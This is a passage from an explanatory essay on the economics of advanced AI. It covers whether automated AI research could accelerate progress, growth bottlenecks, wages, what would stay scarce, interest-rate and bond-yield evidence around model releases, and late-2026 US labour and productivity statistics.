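The claim about ideas is true, but the formula already accounts for it through β, so it doesn't settle the matter. Thorstad's example of Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip capacity, can even support the other side. From 1971 to 2014, chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times in all. Research became 18 times less productive, so keeping pace took 18 times as much effort, which is just over four doublings. Chip capacity therefore doubled about five times for every doubling of effort. That ratio, which equals λ divided by β when growth is steady, is far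 above 1. If research effort had risen in proportion to chip capacity, progress would have accelerated.

Thorstad's last objection is harder to answer because nobody in 1990 could make a faster chip do a chip designer's work. The simple condition assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the technology. If effort rises more slowly, λ has to exceed β by more. Part of the answer is that better software can make AI researchers more numerous as well as cleverer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper from September 2026, describes the loop as an expanding workforce. If a program needs half as much computing power, twice as many copies can run on the same chips, even if no copy is more intelligent.

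### Whether the loop is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the link between research effort and the technology instead of assuming that effort keeps pace. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. By their figures, the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent improving them have both roughly tripled each year, which implies that λ and β are about equal. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. For efficiency to triple again at least as quickly, those 7 points must also triple research effort, which means about 15 percent more effort per point.

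Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later said that AI made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. A figure of 15 percent would require a roughly tenfold gain. The engineers probably overestimated their gain, and faster engineers don't speed up every part of research. On the other hand, 9 percent is an average, and the effect of each point has probably been growing.

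This conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, rather than three. Using that figure lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, and the loop would already be strong enough if the engineers were right. AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They could also ask their managers how much faster research would go with twice the staff or twice the computing power.

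A loop that passes the test may soon stop passing it. AI may speed up the design of algorithms but leave researchers waiting for computers to run experiments. Some improvements work only when developers also train larger models, so better algorithms alone would eventually stop helping. Other improvements have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", and think acceleration is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, than across the whole economy.

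Feedback loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 percent and chip research by 0.4 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7 percent and software research by 0.4 percent. For growth to accelerate after a 1 percent improvement, research has to speed up by more than 1 percent, because growing by the same percentage now takes a larger absolute gain. Progress in one field alone would not be enough, but when both improve by 1 percent, research in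 each speeds up by 1.1 percent and growth accelerates.

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding, which concerns today's partial automation. Tom Davidson's research group gave rougher odds in Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It put the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50 percent, with 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These odds are judgements that draw on work by two of the same economists, so they add little independent support.

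### From better AI to a bigger economy

Rapid improvement in AI doesn't necessarily make the economy grow quickly. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that growth would be explosive if AI could replace human labour. Twice as many workers with twice as many machines can produce about twice as much. If some of the workers do research, technology improves as well, so output more than doubles. Growth hasn't exploded this way because richer societies don't produce proportionally more people. But they could build proportionally more AI workers, so each round of growth would pay for a larger workforce.

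The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this result needs some "mammoth assumptions". One is that the knowledge gained along the way fully offsets the diminishing returns from adding more machines. If land or energy can't grow with the workforce, doubling the number of workers less than doubles output.

The other main objection is that some work may resist automation. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks that are poor substitutes for each other, like growing food and cooking it. Machines do one task, in quantity A, and people do the other, in quantity L. Output is

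Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/A + 0.5/L)

When A and L are both 1, output is 1. If machines become ten times as productive, output rises only to 1.82. However much the machine half of the economy improves, output can at most double, because the first term in the brackets vanishes as A becomes infinite, leaving 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

Now suppose machines learn to do the second task as well as people. The economy can divide its machines between the two tasks so that neither holds the other back. With ten units of machine capacity and one unit of human work, each task gets 5.5 units and output is 5.5. The table compares the two cases, assuming workers earn what their labour adds to output.

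| Machine capacity | Output if people must do one task | Workers' pay | Output if machines can do both | Workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 50.5 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 2.00 | Unlimited | 0.50 |

The ceiling on output depends on how much of the economy still needs human work. If the human task accounted for a tenth of the economy instead of half, output could rise tenfold, and if it accounted for a hundredth, a hundredfold. Workers who lose other jobs can also move into the human task and raise the ceiling further. So even if some jobs will always need people, output could still rise greatly, though the need for people would be a good reason to doubt that growth can accelerate forever.

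Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, draw on an observation that the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Industries that become more productive often shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, while services that improve slowly take up more of it. They conclude that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. He still thinks automating intelligence could well raise American growth above about 2 percent, where it has stayed for 150 years.

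Bottlenecks matter less when people can easily switch to whatever becomes cheap. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, studied 65 American industries and projected that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. They found that Baumol's effect reduces this gain only slightly if consumers substitute readily between industries, or if workers and capital can move freely. Coey (2025) argues that the economy as a whole can grow modestly even while large parts of it change radically and living standards rise substantially.

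The models' predictions depend mainly on whether they assume that machines will remain unable to do some essential task, and on how much the economy depends on that task. Researchers can partly measure this. If work that AI can't do is limiting growth, that work should become more expensive and take a growing share of spending. Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes measuring three things in each field of research, from cancer drugs to software design: the share of tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

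In the model in Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), output eventually grows as fast as computing power if no essential task stays out of AI's reach, and faster if AI also does science. Restrepo concludes that growth need not explode, but he takes the growth of computing power as given, while Davidson and colleagues let higher output speed it up. Growth could be very fast even without an explosion. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), Growiec and Prettner expect growth after full automation to rise towards the historical pace of computing hardware, which they put at 20 to 30 percent a year, enough to double the economy about every three years.

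### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a different reason to expect gradual change. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it, and they argue that adoption can go only as fast as human institutions change. For example, factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they redesigned their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms and regulators to adopt AI slowly, and with good reason, where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

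The length of the delay greatly affects growth: a technology that eventually doubles output adds about 15 percent a year if the change takes five years, but only 1.7 percent a year if it takes forty. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish work that AI could do as cheaply as people from work that it actually does, because regulation or habit may keep people employed. Politics can also delay the data centres that AI runs on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

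AI may spread faster than electricity did, because it arrives over existing networks, can help with its own installation, and lets new companies organise themselves around it from the first day. Growiec and Prettner argue that competition will push firms to hand decisions to AI, since firms that wait for human approval will lose to their rivals. A small firm with no established routines to change might take over a market before the incumbents have finished reorganising. This is less likely in hospitals or courts, where newcomers need permission to operate.

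Slow adoption is a much better objection to sudden economic growth than to an intelligence explosion, because a laboratory can use a new model for research the day it finishes training, even if no hospital ever buys it. However, slow sales would leave less money for chips, which would weaken the economic loop. The measure to watch is how long most employers take to start using a system for a job once it can do that job reliably.

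### What happens to wages

In the two-task example, workers' pay rises from 0.50 towards 2.00 while one task still requires them, because their work is the only thing in short supply. Once machines can do both tasks, pay drops back to 0.50 and stays there, however rich the economy becomes. Automation can therefore raise wages for years and then lower them, so rising pay is poor evidence that workers are safe from further automation.

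In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how automation could affect wages. Wages rise, stagnate or collapse depending on the scenario, as Ruan summarises in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026). Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If there are always enough harder tasks, people keep moving to them and wages can rise forever. If there is a hardest task that people can do, machines can eventually do it too, and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than the economy builds the capital to employ them. The outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get, which is hard to measure in advance, and on the speed of automation, which is easier to measure.

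Restrepo calculates where wages end up if AGI exists and computing power keeps growing. He defines AGI as machines being able to do any job given enough computing power, even if using them would be wasteful. No employer will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that could do the same job. Pay stays above zero because a worker frees up computing power that is useful elsewhere. If a machine in the two-task example needs ten units of capacity to match one unit of human work on the second task, but still only one on the first, workers' pay settles at about 1.15 instead of 0.50.

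This limit also applies to jobs that machines never take. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work that growth requires, which might include energy and science, from supplementary work, which might include hospitality and live performance. He expects machines to take over all the bottleneck work but thinks people may keep much of the supplementary work. Even then, restaurants would replace waiters if their wages rose above the cost of using machines instead.

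Labour's share of income tends to zero because pay has a ceiling and output doesn't. In Restrepo's rough comparison, a human brain may perform between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains perform about 10^26 to 10^28, while the world's computers perform about 10^21. Computing power would have to double another 16 to 23 times to match the human total, and labour's share would keep shrinking after that. However, an AI may need far more or far less computing power than a brain to do the same job. A better measure is what companies pay for the computing power that does, say, an accountant's work.

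Restrepo finds that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could go on producing and earning as much as before, so in a competitive economy the rest of the world can't be paying them less. Some workers could still lose heavily, because the result applies only to total wages.

It also assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. The people in the zone would need farmland and electricity, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges this, but thinks the damage would be limited because AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy. In their review of such models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages may rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. They are more confident that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and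 lower labour's share of income.

Restrepo shows that if computing power is the main constraint, machines take over work gradually, total wages rise, and workers have time to move to other jobs. If the main constraint is knowing how to automate a task, a breakthrough can suddenly eliminate the extra pay for a skill. The difference would matter a great deal to translators and radiologists, even if the long-run outcome is the same.

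### What would stay scarce

According to Ruan, some things could still be scarce even if machines did nearly everything and output were enormous. They include energy, land, minerals, computing equipment, human attention and care, and "positional goods", which people value because others don't have them.

Desirable locations, high rank and human attention are scarce for different reasons. Machines could build a house on every free plot, but only a limited number of houses fit along a particular beach. Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth of anything, however rich everyone becomes. The total amount of human attention is fixed, so people can receive, on average, only as much as they give. An AI companion can provide conversation, but it can't replace the attention of a particular person.

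Energy is different because people can produce much more of it, but not indefinitely. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 terawatts. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year, it would exceed all of that sunlight within about 35 years. More efficient machines or industry in space would postpone the limit. Growiec and Prettner assume that enough investment will keep energy from holding back growth, which is reasonable for a few doublings of the economy but not for twenty.

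Post-scarcity is still possible, since it requires only that most goods be cheap, but some things would still need a price. If a thousand families want ten houses by the sea, there has to be some way to choose who gets them. A queue, a lottery or an official could replace money, but each has its own drawbacks. In the two-task economy, as machine-made goods become almost free, people spend nearly all their income on whatever is still scarce. A family with unlimited food and clothing might therefore worry about money as much as ever because of its rent.

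In his essay on capital after AGI, Laine argues that money would continue for this reason, and because people and firms learn from prices how much others need something. Unless a single AI system planned the whole economy, separate owners would still trade. He also argues that money would buy more than it does now. Today a rich person can't easily buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Musk founded SpaceX and gave it far more money for most of its history, but SpaceX still won. Once anyone can copy the best AI engineer onto more chips, money can buy talent directly, and people who have talent but no money lose their main advantage.

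The argument is convincing about money in general but less so about any particular fortune. An office block may be worth little if nobody commutes, and if machines are abundant, competition may wipe out the profits of the companies that own them. Governments can also tax or seize capital, though Laine doubts that they would redistribute much of it once they no longer depended on people's work.

He doesn't think material poverty is inevitable. By his calculation, American billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times for 1 percent of it to provide $500,000 to every person on Earth. That would take about 42 years at 30 percent annual growth and about 450 years at 2.5 percent. Fast growth would make such generosity very cheap, but someone would still have to choose it, and no production model can predict that choice.

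## What asset prices and economic statistics show so far

Economic models can show what would follow if machines took over most work, but not whether this has begun. To find out, economists look at bond and share prices, which depend on what investors expect, and at official statistics, which record what has happened to jobs, output and pay.

### Why abundance and extinction should both raise interest rates

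People who expect AI to transform the world soon have little reason to save, whether they expect the change to go well or badly. Someone who will be rich in 2040 anyway gains little from an extra thousand dollars that year, and someone who will be dead gains nothing. If many people thought this way, fewer of them would lend, and borrowers would have to offer more interest. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this argument to work out what investors believe about AI. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what is publicly known.)

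The standard formula is

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. ρ (rho) is impatience, which includes the yearly risk of not being alive to spend the money. g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ (gamma) is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1 percent, γ at 1 and g at 2 percent, r is 3 percent. If people come to expect growth of 10 percent, r rises to 11 percent. If they still expect 2 percent growth but see a 5 percent risk of extinction each year, ρ rises to 6 percent and r to 8 percent.

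Real rates on long-term loans were far below these levels in early 2023, when thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5 percent. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were either right to think transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or badly wrong. Transformative AI here means AI that changes living standards or the chance of human survival at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), a fuller version of their argument, shows that standard theory predicts higher rates whether such AI turns out well or badly.

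Low interest rates are strong evidence that investors don't consider such a change nearly certain, but only weak evidence that they rule it out. If investors came to see a 10 percent chance that abundance or extinction would make money useless within thirty years, they would pay about 10 percent less for a bond that pays $100 at the end of that period. That would raise the bond's annual interest rate by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would raise it by about 2.3 points. Long-term real rates rose by more than 2 points between late 2021 and late 2023, mainly because central banks were fighting inflation, so a 0.35-point rise caused by AI would be very hard to spot.

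The formula also treats consumption as a single quantity. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". People eventually have enough if growth only brings more of the same goods, but if it brings medical treatments that nobody can buy today, money may stay valuable to people who are already rich, and they would have a reason to save. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

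### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

Many things besides AI affect the level of interest rates, so Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, looked at how rates, measured by bond yields, changed around AI news. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding the bond until it matures. The yield falls when the bond's price rises. Around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 12 basis points (0.12 percentage points) on average.

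Under the formula, falling yields mean that investors expect less growth, or think both abundance and extinction are less likely. Andrews and Farboodi drew that conclusion in 2025 and suggested that the releases may have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effects on growth. The blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of a later version under the title *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and answered the title's question "No".

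The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* covers 30 release dates from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than ten basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. This time the economists also sorted the releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI, using the median date predicted on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system. That date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was large and statistically significant only around the 17 releases when the date moved earlier.

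To check whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates within each year 5,000 times and measured how yields moved around them. For the 17 releases, chance alone would produce such a large move less than 1 percent of the time in a window of 15 trading days either side of the release, and about 4 percent in a window of 30. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time instead, gave 3 percent and 12 percent for the same windows.

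The pattern holds when any one release is left out, but the data are limited, and leaving out certain pairs or trios makes the result statistically insignificant. The releases are also close together. Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, and each window covers 30 trading days on either side, so an average day that year fell within nearly four windows. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, which works only if the releases affect yields in similar ways and the effects simply add up.

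In 2025 they concluded that investors had lowered their expectations of growth or of extreme outcomes. Their 2026 conclusion is more cautious. Investors may take transformative AI seriously, but they can't tell from the data whether falling yields mean lower or higher expected growth. The new finding about the 17 releases is that yields fell most when forecasters thought AI was advancing faster, which makes simple disappointment with AI's progress an unlikely explanation.

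Oddly, yields didn't rise around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI would exist before 2040, the forecast rose around three of the 13 and fell around only one.

### Competing explanations

If yields fell because investors came to expect **lower growth or fewer extreme outcomes**, they must have changed their minds a great deal. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these become 1.47 and 2.93 points. To fall that far, the yearly chance must have started at 2.93 percent or higher, and a 2.93 percent chance every year means about a 59 percent chance over thirty years. It is hard to believe bond investors thought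 the risk was that high in November 2022.

Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that mature on the same date. Because both would be worthless to their owners after extinction or complete abundance, a change in the odds of either outcome shouldn't affect their relative price. The relative price moved, so changing odds can't be the whole explanation.

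The link between growth and interest rates is less reliable than the formula implies. Andrews and Farboodi cite a comparison of countries by Chow and colleagues in which real rates tend to be higher where growth is higher, but also earlier studies that found a weak or negative relationship.

Yields could also fall because **the gains go to the wealthy**. The economist Caleb Maresca proposed in 2026 that if AI enriches shareholders while people who buy safe bonds expect their wages to suffer, the bond buyers will save more as a precaution, even though the economy is growing faster. In Ricardo Caballero's version, nobody has to become poorer. AI makes rich households richer, and because they save more of what they have, the extra savings push interest rates down. Both mechanisms would lower yields, so bond prices alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

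**AI may also make government debt safer.** In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that when the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises with it but most government spending doesn't. By their reading of official budget figures, when slower growth reduces revenue by a dollar, spending falls by only about eight cents. Faster growth therefore leaves more money to repay bondholders. They calculate that an extra half percentage point of annual growth would hold American government debt to about 124 percent of GDP in 2055, instead of 172 percent.

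On their figures, a very small rise in expected growth would be enough to explain the fall in yields. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would lower yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully priced it in, although a note to the same article puts the figure at 101. They report that yields fell by about 9 basis points over fifteen days around model releases, which would require only about 0.01 percentage points of extra growth. That figure is probably imprecise, since their second estimate for the same case is over 40% higher than the first.

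Some evidence also goes against this account. If AI news made American debt safer, insurance against a US government default should become cheaper around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of this. Congress might also spend the windfall on tax cuts, as Lustig and his co-authors acknowledge it did in 2001 and 2003.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with all these explanations. It adds models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the closed releases and rose by roughly 10 around the open ones, even though the technology in the two groups is similar. The overall effect was close to zero. Investors may think that closed models enrich a few companies while open ones spread the gains more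 widely, or that open models lead more firms to borrow and invest. The release dates may also coincide with other news.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the AGI forecast forward and those that pushed it back, whereas that difference is the main finding of Andrews and Farboodi's 2026 paper. The samples differ, and Andrews and Farboodi report similar results when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two laboratories that released open models. Still, a pattern that depends this much on which releases a researcher includes is a poor basis for any claim about what "the market" believes.

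Company spending points to much higher expectations. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the study as implying high expected economic growth, with a lot of uncertainty. But a handful of executives decide on this spending, and a firm may invest because it fears losing to a rival, even if it doubts that the whole industry will earn the money back.

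### Buying a share of the machines

The simple interest-rate argument leaves out one reason to save more before AI arrives, which is that wealth might determine who owns the machines. Maresca (2025) models this in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, transformative AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives, and each household receives a share of the AI labour that depends on how much capital it owns. In the main case, the share is proportional to capital, so a household with 10 percent more capital than another gets 10 percent more AI labour. In a more unequal case, the share depends on the square of capital, so the same household gets 21 percent more.

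Each household therefore has a reason to build up capital before the others do. Because they all do it, they all consume less without gaining an advantage. The extra capital also lowers the ordinary return on machines and buildings.

In the model, all this saving raises interest rates rather than lowering them. A household's share of AI labour depends on how much capital it owns, not counting loans to others. Lenders therefore give up part of their future share and want interest to make up for it. With dates for AI's arrival based on published forecasts, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent if wealth doesn't affect who gets the AI labour.

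Actual rates are far lower. This suggests that most savers either don't hold the beliefs in the model, which Maresca took from people who follow AI closely, or don't expect ownership to be settled the way the model assumes. The model also keeps total labour fixed, so it leaves out the building of more AI systems. In 2025 Maresca argued that expecting AI should push interest rates up, and a year later that AGI could lower them. Both arguments are coherent, and their conclusions differ depending on who owns what and which assets count. A low interest rate is therefore weaker evidence against transformative AI than the simple formula implies.

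Share prices raise a similar problem. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) proposes that one reason investors buy AI shares is to insure against losing their livelihoods to AI. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface, in which he explains how he set up the agents and warns that one result, Proposition 3, is incorrect as written.

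In the paper's main example, a singularity raises the whole economy's consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 percent less than before. Dividends rise to 3.2 times their old level at AI companies and 1.2 times at other companies. AI shares pay out most when the household most needs money, so it will pay extra for them, much as people buy fire insurance they expect never to use. If such a singularity has a 1 percent chance of happening each period, the ratio of price to dividends is roughly twice as high for AI shares as for other shares.

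Households can't insure themselves fully, because founders and early investors hold much of the AI industry privately. The possibility of extinction lowers the premium, because shares would be worthless to investors who didn't survive. According to Proposition 3, the faulty one, people who can't insure themselves may sensibly want to block AI development even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. Chen notes that the result holds if the model leaves out extinction.

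If Chen is right, fear can make AI shares expensive. Ordinary optimism about profits would also make them expensive, and prices alone don't distinguish the two explanations. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the American stock market as a whole nor the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for many AI companies, moved consistently around model releases. This is some evidence against both explanations, although investors may have known about the models beforehand.

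### Jobs, output and pay in late 2026

Official statistics show that the economy is still close to normal in most respects, though a few figures fit predictions of automation. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell, because people left the labour force (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). The productivity figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

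| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, November 2026 | 4.0% | 4.1% in October |
| Change in the labour force over the past year | −1 million | |
| Output per hour, third quarter, annual rate | +4.9% | Highest since 2020 |
| Output per hour, change over a year | +2.4% | 2.2% average since 1947 |
| Hourly pay and benefits after inflation, change over a year | +0.7% | |
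| Labour's share of output | 52.7% | Lowest since records began in 1947 |

Low unemployment is weaker evidence against displacement than it looks, because the rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If people lose their jobs to AI and stop looking, the rate can fall. But retirements and lower immigration also shrink the labour force. Analysts disagreed about the November figures, and one economist quoted by Rainey called them "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wanted a job already had one.

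The 4.9 percent rise in productivity is striking, but quarterly figures vary widely, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated this one at 3.6 percent. The increase over a full year is a better guide. The bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave an early estimate of that increase, which later data raised to 2.4 percent. This is above the 1.5 percent average from 2007 to 2019 but barely above the average since 1947, a period that includes many years without computers. Productivity at companies outside finance rose 5.0 percent over the year, while manufacturing productivity fell slightly.

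The fall in labour's share of output fits the prediction of mass automation better than any other figure. Over the year, output per hour grew more than three times as fast as real hourly pay, and profits per unit of output at companies outside finance rose by 18.7 percent. But labour's share has been falling since about 2000, long before language models, and economists have blamed globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of a few dominant companies. AI may have added to the recent fall, but it isn't possible to tell from the overall figure by how much.

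Layoffs that companies blame on AI look like more direct evidence. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, counts the cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the November total at 75,321. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of the firm's figures, reports that employers cited AI for 20,992 of these. From January to November, they cited it for 142,393 cuts, or 21 percent of all announced cuts. The number of cuts attributed to AI over those eleven months was 160 percent higher than a year earlier.

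That growth is fast, but American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts they blamed on AI are less than 1 percent of the total over the same period. Total announced cuts fell by 41 percent from the year before, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Employers' explanations are not very reliable, because a company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI, and one that is replacing people may prefer not to mention it. The count also excludes jobs that a company never fills.

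### Feared and actual job losses

Workers expect much more displacement than has happened so far. For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among those who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who didn't.

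For comparison, about 16 percent of American workers lose a job for any reason in a given year, which would come to at most 29 percent over two years. Workers therefore expect AI alone to cause at least two-thirds as many job losses as all causes combined normally do.

Heavier users of AI worried more about losing their own jobs. An extra ten hours of use a week went with an extra 3.2 percentage points of feared job loss, even among people in similar occupations. Among AI users with below-average fear, 48.5 percent used it for writing, compared with 33.9 percent of the more fearful, who were more likely to use it for programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues think people start to worry when they see AI do the central part of their job. In Anthropic's survey of the public, daily users worried less about job losses, but that survey was about jobs in general and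 this one was about the respondent's own job.

Hartley and colleagues then checked whether the losses had happened by comparing occupations where language models could save a lot of time with those where they could save little, before and after ChatGPT's release. For every additional ten percentage points of predicted AI use in an occupation, job postings fell by 2.7 percent, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

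They say this rules out anything close to the displacement that people fear, but the margins of error are wide enough to allow an increase of up to 0.37 percentage points in the share of workers who become unemployed each month. That share is usually about 1.1 percent, so a third more people could be losing their jobs in those occupations without the study detecting it. With a different measure of exposure, based on how people actually use Anthropic's models, job postings fell by a statistically significant 11 percent. Hartley and colleagues distrust that measure because firms that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI. Their concern is reasonable, but the finding on postings then depends on which measure is right. The postings data also stop in February 2025, before the most capable systems existed.

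Studies of young workers give the clearest signs of harm. Using payroll records, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. There was no similar fall among more experienced workers in the same occupations. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini Maasoum, who used CVs and job postings, found that firms adopting generative AI employed fewer junior workers than other firms, mostly because they hired fewer.

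AI may not be the only cause, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology firms were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. However, the Stanford economists found the same pattern when they left out technology firms.

In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys about AI to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours in exposed occupations. These results can all be true, because a company can stop hiring graduates without laying anyone off, and people in their early twenties in exposed occupations are too small a group to change national employment much. The first people hurt would be those who were never hired, and most layoff statistics don't include them.

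### How much AI research AI does

The fastest automation may be happening inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, and Claude could lead a piece of work but still need help to finish it, so the increase is probably more informative than the 26 percent figure itself.

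Even taken at face value, 26 percent would not make research much faster. If that part of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work is a bottleneck and, as in the wider economy, it holds things back much less once little of it is left:

| Share of the work that takes no time | Speed of research |
|---|---|
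| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the speed-up comes as automation nears completion, so a company could automate half of its research and still see only a modest change. This is a simplification, because researchers whom AI frees from one task can speed up another, and because experiments still take computer time. But it shows why slow progress at 26 percent automation is weak evidence of what would happen at 95 percent. National employment figures would hardly change even if the leading AI companies automated all their research, because those companies employ so few people.

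### What a late and sudden change would look like beforehand

Current data rule out some strong claims. Explosive growth has not begun, since output per hour is growing by 2.4 percent a year. AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, even if unemployment statistics miss some people who have stopped looking for work. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that AI would replace most office workers by 2026 was wrong.

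The data are a much weaker guide to 2030 or 2035. Suppose AI systems working by themselves produce the equivalent of 0.5 percent of today's economy, and their output doubles every year. They add 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first year, 1 in the second, then 2, 4 and 8. The first two years would look like an ordinary boom, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has just revised its estimate of yearly productivity growth by 0.3 points. The statistics might become clear only a year or two before the largest changes.

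Wages could give even less warning because, as in the two-task example, they may keep rising until machines learn the last essential task.

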